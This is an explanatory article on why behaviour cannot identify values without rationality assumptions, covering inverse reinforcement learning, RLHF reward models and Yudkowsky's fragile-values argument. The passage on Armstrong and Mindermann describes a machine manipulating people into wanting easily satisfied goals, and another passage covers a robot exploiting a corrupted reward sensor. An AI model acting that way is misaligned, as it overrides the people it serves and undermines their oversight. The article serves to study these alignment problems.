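# Impossibility results on inferring values from behaviour, and why reward modeling went on largely unchanged

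## Background: rewards, behaviour and how reward models are trained

Value learning is the area of artificial intelligence research that tries to get machines to work out what people want, so that programmers don't have to specify it. The usual evidence is behaviour, including which of two options a person picks. Since 2000, theorists have proved a series of results about the limits of this evidence. Behaviour cannot determine what a person values without an assumption about how rationally the person acts. According to a related argument, a machine that captures human values almost correctly may still cause a disaster if it pursues them with enough power. During the same years, AI companies began to train their main products on people's choices, using a very simple assumption about rationality.

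Researchers turned to learning rewards because goals are hard to write out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of teaching a robot to scramble an egg. A programmer can try to score the robot's sensor readings, but the robot will often get a high score in a way nobody wanted. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient, uses the example of driving, where the programmer would have to list everything a good driver does and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign.

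### The terms, with one household as the example

Take a woman, Maria, who comes home from work each evening and either cooks or orders a takeaway.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome or action. Researchers use it to state what an agent wants or what they are training it to pursue. For example, Maria's reward function might give 10 to a cooked meal and 6 to a takeaway. A *policy* is a full description of what an agent does in every situation, such as "order on workdays, cook at weekends". *Regret* is how much worse a policy does than the best possible one under a given reward function. With the numbers above, ordering every night has a regret of 4 points a night, because cooking every night is best. If the two numbers were swapped, the same policy would have no regret, so regret is meaningful only once someone has decided which reward function is right.

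In the formal setting, an agent moves through a sequence of states, and its performance is the total reward it can expect over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a policy's regret as the highest achievable expected total minus the policy's own expected total. They use *planner* for the rule that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including biases and mistakes.

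Nobody observes Maria's planner, so anyone who wants to learn her reward function has to assume something about it. That assumption is the *human model*, which much of the research literature calls a "behavioural model". Suppose she orders a takeaway every evening for a month. If the human model assumes she is a perfect maximiser, a takeaway must be worth at least as much to her as cooking. If it assumes she knows what is good for her but is too tired at seven o'clock to do it, cooking may well be worth more to her, even though her orders are the same.

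Most methods assume *Boltzmann rationality*, a weaker assumption than perfect rationality. Under it, people choose better options more often but make random errors, which become more frequent as the options get closer in value. If Maria orders takeaway on nineteen evenings out of twenty, this implies that she values it much more than cooking, while ordering on eleven out of twenty implies that she values it only slightly more. Boltzmann rationality allows for occasional mistakes, but not for a habit that consistently goes against what she wants.

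Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. So outside very narrow domains, every human model is wrong to some degree. This mismatch is called *misspecification*, and its existence does not settle how much harm it does.

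### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, researchers supply a reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Economists had long done something similar when they inferred consumers' preferences from their purchases. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the machine-learning version in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as the problem of finding which reward functions make a given policy optimal.

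Their simplest case is very generous to the learner. The learner knows the environment, sees the whole policy, and may take for granted that the agent acts optimally. Label the actions so that the observed policy takes action 1 in every state. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action 1, let Pₐ be the same table for some other action a, let I be the identity matrix, and let R be the list of rewards, one per state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

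(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

In this formula, (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it sticks to its policy. Multiplying that by P₁ gives the expected total after one more step of the policy, and multiplying by Pₐ gives the expected total after one step of deviation followed by a return to the policy. The condition requires the first to be at least as large as the second in every state, so that deviating never helps.

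Now suppose Maria's two kinds of evening are two states, she can freely choose which comes next, and she always chooses takeaway. The matrix calculation then shows only that the reward of takeaway is at least the reward of cooking. Observing her for a century yields the same inequality as observing her for a month. Rewards of 1 for takeaway and 0 for cooking satisfy it, as do 100 and 99, or −3 and −50.

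A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any policy in any environment, because every course of action is then equally good and therefore optimal. Ng and Russell called the existence of a large set of fitting reward functions "degeneracy" and treated it as a key issue for all three of their algorithms.

Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by rules of thumb. One rule prefers reward functions under which the observed action beats the next best by as wide a margin as possible, within a bound on the size of the rewards. Another prefers small rewards that are zero in most states. These rules exclude the silly answer and make the problem solvable by standard linear programming, but they add no evidence. In Maria's case, the first rule would make the gap between takeaway and cooking as wide as the bound permits, although she has shown only that takeaway is no worse. As The Gradient notes,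 Ng and Russell also listed agents who act suboptimally as an important problem for later work.

### What it means for data to identify a reward function

Data *identify* a reward function if enough of them would rule out every other candidate. Hardly any data meet this standard, and a weaker one is more useful. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) represent a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can distinguish R₁ from R₂. They represent the intended use as a second function g, which might return the best policy for a reward function. The data are good enough for that use if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

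Whether the data are ambiguous therefore depends on what the inferred reward function will be used for. We can order Maria's dinner based on her behaviour alone, because takeaway is an optimal choice under every reward function that fits it, including the all-zero one. But her behaviour doesn't determine whether she would rather cook than wait two hours for a delivery, because those reward functions differ on how much better takeaway is than cooking.

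Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divided the ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity comes from the way a reward function is written down. It is permanent but harmless, because adding the same constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged in every possible environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states create the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

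A larger family of changes to the reward is harmless when the reward can depend on the whole step from one state to the next, as Skalse and colleagues allow. *Potential shaping* adds reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts it again when the agent leaves. Over an infinite run these additions and subtractions cancel, except for an amount that depends only on where the agent started. The policy can't affect that amount, so the best policies stay the best.

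*Experimental* ambiguity comes from a lack of evidence, so more evidence can resolve it. Amin and Singh illustrate it with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Either only x is rewarding, or a second square y, which lies on some of the shortest paths, may also carry a smaller reward. The agent's behaviour in this maze fits both explanations, but a maze with different walls can distinguish them. In one layout, the agent goes to y when reaching x takes at least 11 steps and reaching y takes at most 4, which allows a numerical comparison of the two rewards.

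An experimenter who can build any environment can infer an agent's rewards with a short procedure. The experimenter offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, to find the best and worst states. For each other state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α by repeated halving until the agent is indifferent, and this value determines the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

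Amin and Singh thought such an all-powerful experimenter was unrealistic, and they also studied one who could only move walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. When a learner saw only one maze, its largest error on any square averaged more than 5, even with the best of over a thousand combinations of maze and settings. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) extended the idea to an agent that acts for a human in one task after another and receives a demonstration each time its choice surprises the human.

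Observing the agent in more environments has two limits. No number of experiments can rule out the all-zero reward function, so Amin and Singh require their algorithm to succeed only if the agent cares about something, which seems a small concession. The more serious limit is that the agent must act optimally in every environment. If Maria always did what was best by her own values, watching her on evenings when the delivery is slow, or when somebody has already chopped the vegetables, would determine the gap between her two rewards. But if she is tired on all those evenings too, the extra observations carry the same distortion. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of ambiguity, which comes from irrationality and which more environments may not remove. Their no-free-lunch theorem formalises it.

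### How developers train a reward model

IRL in its usual form needs a person who can perform the task. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Their method is the basis of what is now called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and in outline it has three steps:

1. People compare. The system produces two outputs and a person picks the better one. In the 2017 experiments the outputs were video clips one to two seconds long, and a contractor needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison.
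2. Developers fit a *reward model*, a neural network that scores outputs, so that its scores predict the comparisons. This step needs a human model, and Christiano and colleagues used a form of Boltzmann rationality, in which the chance of picking a clip depends exponentially on its total reward.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the AI system until its outputs score highly.

The steps ran side by side, so people kept judging clips from the improving agent. Christiano and colleagues found that this stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach the backflip, and people gave feedback on less than one per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. Representational ambiguity arose here too, because comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores. The team simply rescaled the scores to a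 mean of zero and a fixed spread.

With language models, people compare texts instead of clips. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Forty contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts. The team fitted a reward model to the rankings and used it for reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

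Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) make the general argument for this approach in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They separate learning what to achieve, which is the reward model's part, from learning how to achieve it. The programme rests on two assumptions: that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Among the shortcomings of IRL, they list that a reward of zero is always a solution and that the problem in full generality is impossible, citing Armstrong and Mindermann. They add that telling a machine you want coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making it yourself for several days while the machine watches. They treat these as difficulties of IRL "taken as it is", and they count IRL as one form of reward modeling, in which the feedback consists of demonstrations.

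### Who did the work, and what is in dispute

The theory and the engineering came mostly from different institutions. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote their paper at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and Armstrong was also affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. Skalse was affiliated with the Future of Humanity Institute too, and Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the 2022 paper on identifiability. On the engineering side, the 2017 paper on comparing clips had three authors from DeepMind, including Jan Leike, and two from OpenAI, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Leike later co-led the OpenAI team that made InstructGPT.

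There are three competing views of what the impossibility results mean for reward modeling. The most pessimistic is that they defeat any plan to learn what people value and give it to a powerful optimiser, because behaviour doesn't determine values and even a small error in them could be ruinous. On this view, reward modeling becomes such a plan if pushed far enough. The second view is that the results don't apply to reward modeling, because a reward model only has to score outputs in a limited domain, with people correcting it along the way, and it can do that without recovering anyone's values. The third is that reward modeling has the same problem in the human model that turns comparisons into scores, and that the damage is a matter of degree that has to be measured. Much therefore depends on how far a wrong human model distorts the learned reward, and on whether that distortion grows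 as AI systems optimise harder against it.

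## The case that behaviour alone cannot reveal values

Watching a person in more environments resolves some of the ambiguity in their behaviour. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons of video clips, considered the case where a machine has complete information about a person's behaviour. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, he described the "easy goal inference problem", in which a machine has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The machine must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open, and he thought it would stay very tough even if the person made simple decisions in a toy universe.

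Maria's table would list her dinner order on every evening of every life she might lead, and what she would say if asked whether she regretted it. A machine with this table could imitate her perfectly, including by ordering a takeaway on workdays. When the goal is imitation, a more accurate model is a better one. But Christiano points out that even a perfectly accurate model only lets a machine mimic humans, while many important uses of AI call for better decisions than any available expert can make. To do better than Maria, the machine has to know which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard. That requires a model of her mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair".

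The error models in use are very simple. Some add random noise to the learner's observations, and others assume Boltzmann rationality. Christiano thinks human decisions come instead from a messy set of interacting processes that evolution optimised for reproduction, and that describing how people fall short of rationality is probably no easier than describing all their behaviour. Choosing the model that predicts best, as machine learning usually does, cannot solve this problem, because accuracy does not separate the good part of a decision from the bad part. Two models of Maria's mistakes that predict the same orders are equally accurate. Christiano worried that cognitive science would end up showing that the question wasn't well defined.

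He made an exception for narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He did not expect the same method to work for designing a city or running a company.

### Planners, rewards and a cup of tea

Christiano's essay describes a difficulty but doesn't prove that it is insurmountable. Armstrong and Mindermann supplied the theorems in a 2018 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Like Christiano, they assume the learner knows everything it could observe, namely the environment and the person's whole policy π. Each reward function R takes values between −1 and 1, and a planner p maps every such function to a policy. The pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person if p(R) = π, and the learner's task is to find the right compatible pair.

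The planner covers reward functions the person doesn't have as well as the one they do. It describes what Maria would do if she wanted something else, which nobody can observe. The learner is like someone told only that an unknown function, applied to an unknown number, gives 12.

Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into π. One such planner ignores its input and always returns π. The theorem also states that for every planner that can produce π, there is a reward function from which it does so, which is true by definition. So a person's behaviour places no restriction on their reward function, and it excludes only planners that could never produce that behaviour.

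Suppose somebody offers Maria tea or coffee and she picks tea. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What would please her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, likes tea | picks the option with the higher reward | +1 | −1 | tea |
| Perverse, hates tea | picks the option with the lower reward | −1 | +1 | coffee |
| Indifferent | picks tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | either |

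Offering Maria tea and coffee a thousand times doesn't help, because a perverse Maria would pick tea every time too. A longer menu doesn't help either, because whichever drink she picks would be her favourite if she is rational and her least favourite if she is perverse.

Probabilities do not remove the difficulty. A statistician would want to know how likely the observed policy is under each reward function, and calculate

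P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p).

The sum runs over all planners, so it cannot be computed without P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that what ought to be doesn't follow from what is alone. Here the facts are Maria's choices, and inferring her values from them also requires an assumption about how well she chooses.

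### What a wrong explanation costs

Now suppose a machine must serve Maria a drink, knowing only that she once picked tea. If it serves tea and she likes tea, it earns +1, the best possible result. If she is perverse, serving tea earns −1 when coffee would have earned +1, so the machine's regret is 2, the maximum in this example. Serving coffee leads to the same regret if she likes tea.

Flipping a coin is safer because the expected reward is then 0 whether she likes tea or hates it, so the regret is 1, half the maximum. No policy can guarantee a lower regret. If the machine serves tea with probability q, its regret is 2(1 − q) if she likes tea and 2q if she hates it, and the larger of these is always at least 1. A machine that cannot randomise risks a regret of 2 whatever it serves.

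*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the general version. It considers agents whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a household robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and registers the maximum reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and any corruption of the signal is possible. For every world in which the true reward of a state is r, there is therefore a mirror world in which it is 1 − r and the corruption cancels the difference. The agent sees the same signal in both worlds, so it behaves identically in both.

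Let G be the total true reward the agent expects over t steps in the original world, M the most any policy could get there, and m the least. In the mirror world the agent gets t − G, and the best policy gets t − m. The two regrets are

M − G in the original world, and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world.

The policy's regrets in the two worlds add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy in the original world. Choosing the world where this gap is largest gives the theorem that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst policy's. The robot may avoid the shower and bake cakes, but it cannot rule out that the cake reward is the corrupt one. Armstrong and Mindermann carry the bound over to value learning because a machine that knows nothing about the person's reward function is in the same position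 as one whose reward signal may be corrupt in any way.

Everitt and colleagues did not find their theorem surprising, since it allows the true reward and the observed reward to be unconnected. They took it as a reason to specify the connection, for example by assuming that the observed reward is reliable in certain states, such as when the agent is back in the laboratory. A value learner likewise has to specify how behaviour is connected to values.

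What counts as manipulation also depends on the choice between compatible pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements, see them buy the product, and conclude that they like it. In their formal version, the machine can change a person's behaviour so that they pursue a reward function of the machine's choosing. The behaviour fits an account in which the person is rational throughout but wants different things after the interference, and also one in which their wants stay the same and their behaviour is forced. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting a person in a situation where their own policy leads to high regret, a definition that has meaning only after someone has chosen one of the accounts. They also argue that a machine could benefit from interfering even if it thought the account with new wants very unlikely, because it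 could choose wants that are very easy to satisfy.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

The half-maximal bound concerns the worst case, and nobody takes the perverse Maria seriously. If the machine had grounds to give her a probability of one per cent, the expected regret of serving tea would be only 0.02. Scientists usually find such grounds in Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data. The rule normally makes learning possible despite "no free lunch" theorems like that of Everitt and colleagues, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that it doesn't do so for inferring values from behaviour.

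They measure the simplicity of an object by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Then they exhibit three compatible pairs that they call degenerate:

- The person wants nothing. The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner returns π regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. The reward function R_π gives 1 for the action the person takes in each state and 0 for any other, and a greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
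- The person wants to avoid everything they do. The reward function is −R_π, and an anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

If Maria chooses tea over another drink once, the sensible explanation is that she is rational and likes tea. Explaining her whole life this way is absurd, because it implies that she wanted to lose her keys and misread the train timetable.

Proposition 7 places these pairs among the simplest that fit. Take the shortest compatible pair (p, R), whatever it happens to be. A program that outputs it needs only a few more instructions to apply p to R, which yields π. From π, a few more instructions build each degenerate pair. The program can wrap π in a planner that ignores its input, or it can write a reward function that checks whether an action is the one π would take, and then attach a simple search for the highest reward. Reversing two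 signs gives the anti-greedy version. If c is the combined length of such additions, then

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(shortest compatible pair) + c,

where K stands for Kolmogorov complexity. None of the degenerate pairs can be much longer than the best competitor, however cleverly that competitor describes the person.

Proposition 8 concerns the planner and reward function that a sensible observer would accept. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. Suppose Maria wants to stay healthy but gives in to tiredness at seven o'clock. Her behaviour fits equally well with an account in which she wants to ruin her health and keeps failing in the corresponding way, and that account needs only two more minus signs. A programmer could easily forbid a reward function that is zero everywhere, but the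 negative of the true one is harder to exclude because it is just as detailed. A machine that maximised it would do Maria as much harm as it could.

"Comparable" complexity is a loose notion, though, and small differences in length can matter. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra binary digit, so an explanation that is ten digits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. If the sensible pair were the shortest of all, the two minus signs in its mirror image would reduce the mirror image's weight, perhaps heavily. The propositions do not settle which pair gets more weight when the lengths are this close. They do show that the margin between compatible pairs stays the same however much behaviour is observed, because all of these pairs predict the same behaviour. A researcher who distrusts a narrow verdict from simplicity therefore cannot resolve it by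 waiting for more data, as is possible in most sciences.

A preference for shorter pairs favours the degenerate pairs over the sensible one only if the sensible pair is clearly longer than the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is (Conjecture 9) but do not prove it. They say a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and that such a definition would probably solve the whole problem.

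Part of the argument is that a sensible account of a person has to include a lot of numerical detail about bias. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The account has to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another part is that judgements about rationality depend on who makes them. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which answers to the Allais paradox, a famous puzzle about gambles, are rational, and some changed their minds when an experimenter argued with them. Even the order of the questions affects how people assess their own values. So an account of someone's biases also contains information about the person who wrote it. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked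 for a simple rule for inferring what people want from what they do, and they haven't found one.

These arguments show that a sensible pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than necessary. A human being's policy is also enormously complicated, and a description of the person's wants and weaknesses might be the most compact way to generate it. The sensible pair does contain information that the policy lacks, but this doesn't rule it out as the simplest explanation. Any program contains information that its output lacks, such as which of many possible programs it is, and can still be the shortest program for that output.

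The better argument for the conjecture concerns regret, meaning how far the person falls short of what they want. Under a sensible pair, regret varies between situations, while under the degenerate pairs it is zero or some other constant everywhere. The sensible pair must therefore be at least as long as the shortest program that gives both the policy and the regret in every situation. It can match the minimum length only if some short calculation derives the regret from the policy. Nobody has found such a calculation, which is evidence for the conjecture, though not strong evidence, since few people have looked for one in this form.

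A sceptic can also object that the same reasoning applies to physics. A complete record of events has a degenerate explanation too, in which the only law of nature is that this record happens, yet physicists don't give up on finding real laws. The cases differ in what people need from an explanation. Any explanation that fits is enough to predict events, or to predict what Maria will do. But serving her well requires separating her wants from her mistakes, and the explanations that fit her behaviour lead to opposite choices of drink. This reply is less convincing for physicists who want to know what would have happened under conditions that never arose, because they also need a particular split, between laws and starting conditions.

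### The choice of programming language and of data

Program length depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long, and that their result is false in that language. They therefore restrict it to "c-reasonable" languages, in which none of the constructions above adds more than c to the length of a pair. What makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem, but the constructions need only a loop, a comparison and a change of sign, and a language that required long programs for these would be strange. For a language to express the true account of human wants in a short program, someone would have had to build that account into it.

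Another possible fix is to count a pair's running time as well as its length. The greedy pair looks inefficient because, to choose an action, it has to check whether Maria would take each possible action, which means simulating her many times. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting running time still doesn't single out the sensible pair. The pair with zero reward runs as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pairs can too if the planner can read the reward function's source code, because the planner can then detect that the reward function simulates the policy, and run the policy just once. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered limiting the complexity of the planner alone or of the reward function alone, which fails because each degenerate pair has one very simple half. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not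 a pair that uses one of them in some situations and another elsewhere.

Practical machine learning uses regularisation, various penalties that push a model towards simpler solutions, instead of Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute in general. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who introduced Armstrong's essay on the result in an Alignment Forum series, noted that the proof does not clearly extend to arbitrary regularisation. He took it as suggesting that regularisation would also be insufficient, and the theorem supports no stronger conclusion.

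Restricting the evidence to behaviour excludes less than it seems to, because behaviour includes speech. Asking Maria what she wants therefore doesn't get around the problem. Her remark that she wishes she had cooked is one more action, and the learner has to decide whether she means it, is being polite, or is wrong about herself. Data on the inner workings of her brain would be a different kind of evidence, and Armstrong and Mindermann discuss whether it would help. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win. If her decision procedure estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants the money. If it estimates them from Bob's confidence and calls when they are bad,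 she wants to flatter him. She calls in both cases, but examining her decision procedure would show which she wants.

Knowing an agent's internal procedure reveals its values only if the parts of the procedure mean what their labels suggest, and the parts of a brain have no labels. Armstrong's essay gives an example in which we know the whole program but still can't tell what the agent wants. An agent presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and from then on it presses another. The same program is consistent with the switch being coercive surgery that overrides what the agent wants, a release from tedious obligations that lets it do what it always wanted, or a change in what gives it pleasure.

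### Assumptions weaker than rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are premises about what people value or what counts as a mistake. Observation cannot supply these premises. They consider Boltzmann rationality too strong an assumption, because it leaves out bias, and simplicity too weak, and they hope that something between the two will be enough.

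Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who don't yet know what they like, such as a film viewer who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. They assume only that the person's average regret per choice shrinks to zero over time. In the simplest setting, where the person faces the same choice repeatedly, an observer who always guesses that the latest choice is the best one has a total regret at most 1 higher than the person's. But the observer can't reliably infer how much better one option is than another. For any method of inference, there is a learner of this kind for whom the error in the estimated rewards doesn't shrink to zero, however long the observer watches. If the person's choices also converge to Boltzmann rationality with a known error rate, the observer can work out the sizes of the rewards from the frequency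 of each choice, after fixing what the rewards add up to.

Learning more about a person's values requires a stronger premise, and even the weakest premise, that average regret shrinks over time, is restrictive. It excludes Maria if she would rather cook but is too tired to on every workday of her life, because her average regret never shrinks.

### The objection that people read each other well

An obvious objection is that people infer values from behaviour every day. Friends guess what Maria wants from how she behaves, she agrees with their guesses, and the guesses help them predict what she does next. In *Is my result wrong*, an essay on this objection, Armstrong accepts all of these observations. He suggests that evolution gave people similar mental machinery for estimating one another's wishes, which he calls empathy modules, along with machinery that turns those estimates into predictions.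 Different observers therefore reach similar conclusions about Maria, and she roughly agrees with them when she applies the same machinery to herself. On his account, the predictions tend to come true because the two kinds of machinery evolved together.

On this account, people can infer wishes from behaviour because they share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour. Armstrong says that both sides are correct, because the inference is impossible without assumptions but works with the ones people share. He recommends trusting intuition when one person is trying to understand another. The mental modules that supply these assumptions work only in typical situations, though, and vary somewhat between people and cultures. Problems arise with machines that lack these modules and might change the world in ways that the modules have never had to handle.

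Armstrong's example is a programmer who builds a clickbait detector. She collects examples, trains a neural network and adjusts it until the results look decent. She uses her own empathy module to judge whether an article is one that people click on but don't really want to read, though the process feels like ordinary debugging. Armstrong doesn't object to this as long as programmers realise they are doing it. He expects the detector to work poorly on unfamiliar material and for people whose judgements differ from hers.

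A commenter on the essay objected that the mathematics attaches a property called "values" to people without connecting it to anything observable, so nothing observable can determine it. With the words swapped, the same argument would prove that computers have no files. In practice it is enough to define files roughly as what the file viewer displays, and a rough definition of values, such as "people's actions serve their values better than most possible actions would", may be enough too. This is a fair objection to reading the theorem as showing that people have no values, but it doesn't get around the theorem, because the rough definition is a normative assumption. A rough definition also works less well for values than for files, since everyone agrees on what the file viewer displays, while people disagree about which of Maria's evenings count as lapses.

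In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), Armstrong went further and argued that a person's preferences are an interpretation that observers adopt for a purpose, not a fact about the person. He took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one treats a thing as a rational agent in order to predict it. The purpose of Armstrong's stance is instead to find out which preferences to satisfy, and a good way of predicting people need not be a good guide to that. He imagined a superintelligent AI that could predict and manipulate humans perfectly and still conclude that they were fully rational, and he thought it would not be mistaken.

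A reader with the username Veedrac, whose comment had prompted the essay, disagreed. He compared preferences to temperature. The numbers on a thermometer are a convention, and one could build a scale that runs backwards, but some things really are hotter than others. Likewise, many reward functions may describe Maria equally well, but the states her mind is in still make it a fact that she likes some experiences better than others. He added that a real person who competently pursues good outcomes and one who incompetently pursues bad ones might differ in complexity even if the corresponding mathematical functions don't. The disagreement is about whether an observer who understood minds completely would see what people want, or would first need a human way of looking at them. If Veedrac is right, a learner with access to the brain might be able to infer preferences, but his argument offers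 little help to a learner that has only behaviour, which is the case the theorem covers.

Both sides assume that there are preferences to describe. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) rejects the idea that fixed preferences cause behaviour. In this theory, a person's mind completes patterns using memory, social context and identity, and constructs "preferences" in the process. Acting rationally is a social script that people learn. The theory is meant to explain everything that reward-based theories do, but with fewer assumptions, because it doesn't need a separate utility function for every context. If it is right, Christiano's fear was justified and there is no stored reward function for any method to find, whatever the method assumes about mistakes. A machine could still try to infer what Maria would endorse in a given context, but it would have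 to choose the context.

### Older forms of the problem

Economists encountered the problem first. Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, which he was developing in the 1940s, infers what consumers prefer from what they buy by assuming they buy rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann say this assumption is often an acceptable approximation, but they point out that a person who fails at something achievable didn't necessarily want to fail. The AI Safety Book's *Preferences* chapter distinguishes revealed preferences, which observers infer from choices, from idealised preferences, which people would hold with perfect information and judgement. Under Samuelson's assumption the two are the same, at least for a well-informed shopper.

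Later economists asked almost the same question as the machine-learning theorists. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, they explain a person's choices over time by a discount factor, a reward function and beliefs about what each action will lead to. Several papers from 1993 onwards showed that the choices do not determine this combination without further restrictions. This is partly because, with S situations and A actions, the reward function contains S × A free numbers, while the choice probabilities contain only S × (A − 1), since they must add up to 1 in each situation. To identify the reward function, economists impose one restriction for each situation and assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Sometimes they instead treat the rewards as known and infer the beliefs. For example, if a player who is serving gets 1 for winning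 the game and 0 otherwise, economists can infer the player's beliefs from the choices.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Donald Davidson described a similar problem in interpreting language. His "radical interpreter" has to understand a speaker of an unknown language, and can observe only which sentences the speaker accepts as true and in what circumstances. Whether the speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what she believes. The interpreter knows neither, just as a value learner knows neither the reward function nor the planner. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right by the interpreter's own standards and works out the meanings from there. Unlike Armstrong, who saw such an assumption as one stance among several, Davidson thought charity was necessary, because someone whose beliefs came out mostly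 false would not be recognisable as having beliefs at all.

Applying the principle of charity to wants rules out the possibility that Maria hates whatever she chooses. It helps much less in deciding whether she prefers a takeaway or would rather cook but is too tired, because she would be reasonable in either case.

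## The case that a small error in values is enough for disaster

If a machine wrongly concludes that Maria prefers takeaways to cooking, she misses some meals she would have enjoyed, and she can complain or switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a mistake of about this size would be ruinous in a machine powerful enough to decide how the future goes. In his essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail, along with the standards people use to revise them.

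Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind that had almost every human value but lacked the wish not to do the same thing over and over would search for the best experience it could produce. Once further searching was no longer worthwhile, it would repeat that experience until the end of time, everywhere it could reach. People might find the experience wonderful once, but Yudkowsky thinks a universe of nothing else would be pointless.

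Yudkowsky gives two more cases. A mind might value the feelings of making a discovery or finding love without caring whether these things happened, so it would settle for the feelings. Another might have every human value except the value of conscious experience, and would go on making real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy. He says he doesn't know whether this second case is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose loss alone would be enough for disaster, but he doesn't think this is true of every value.

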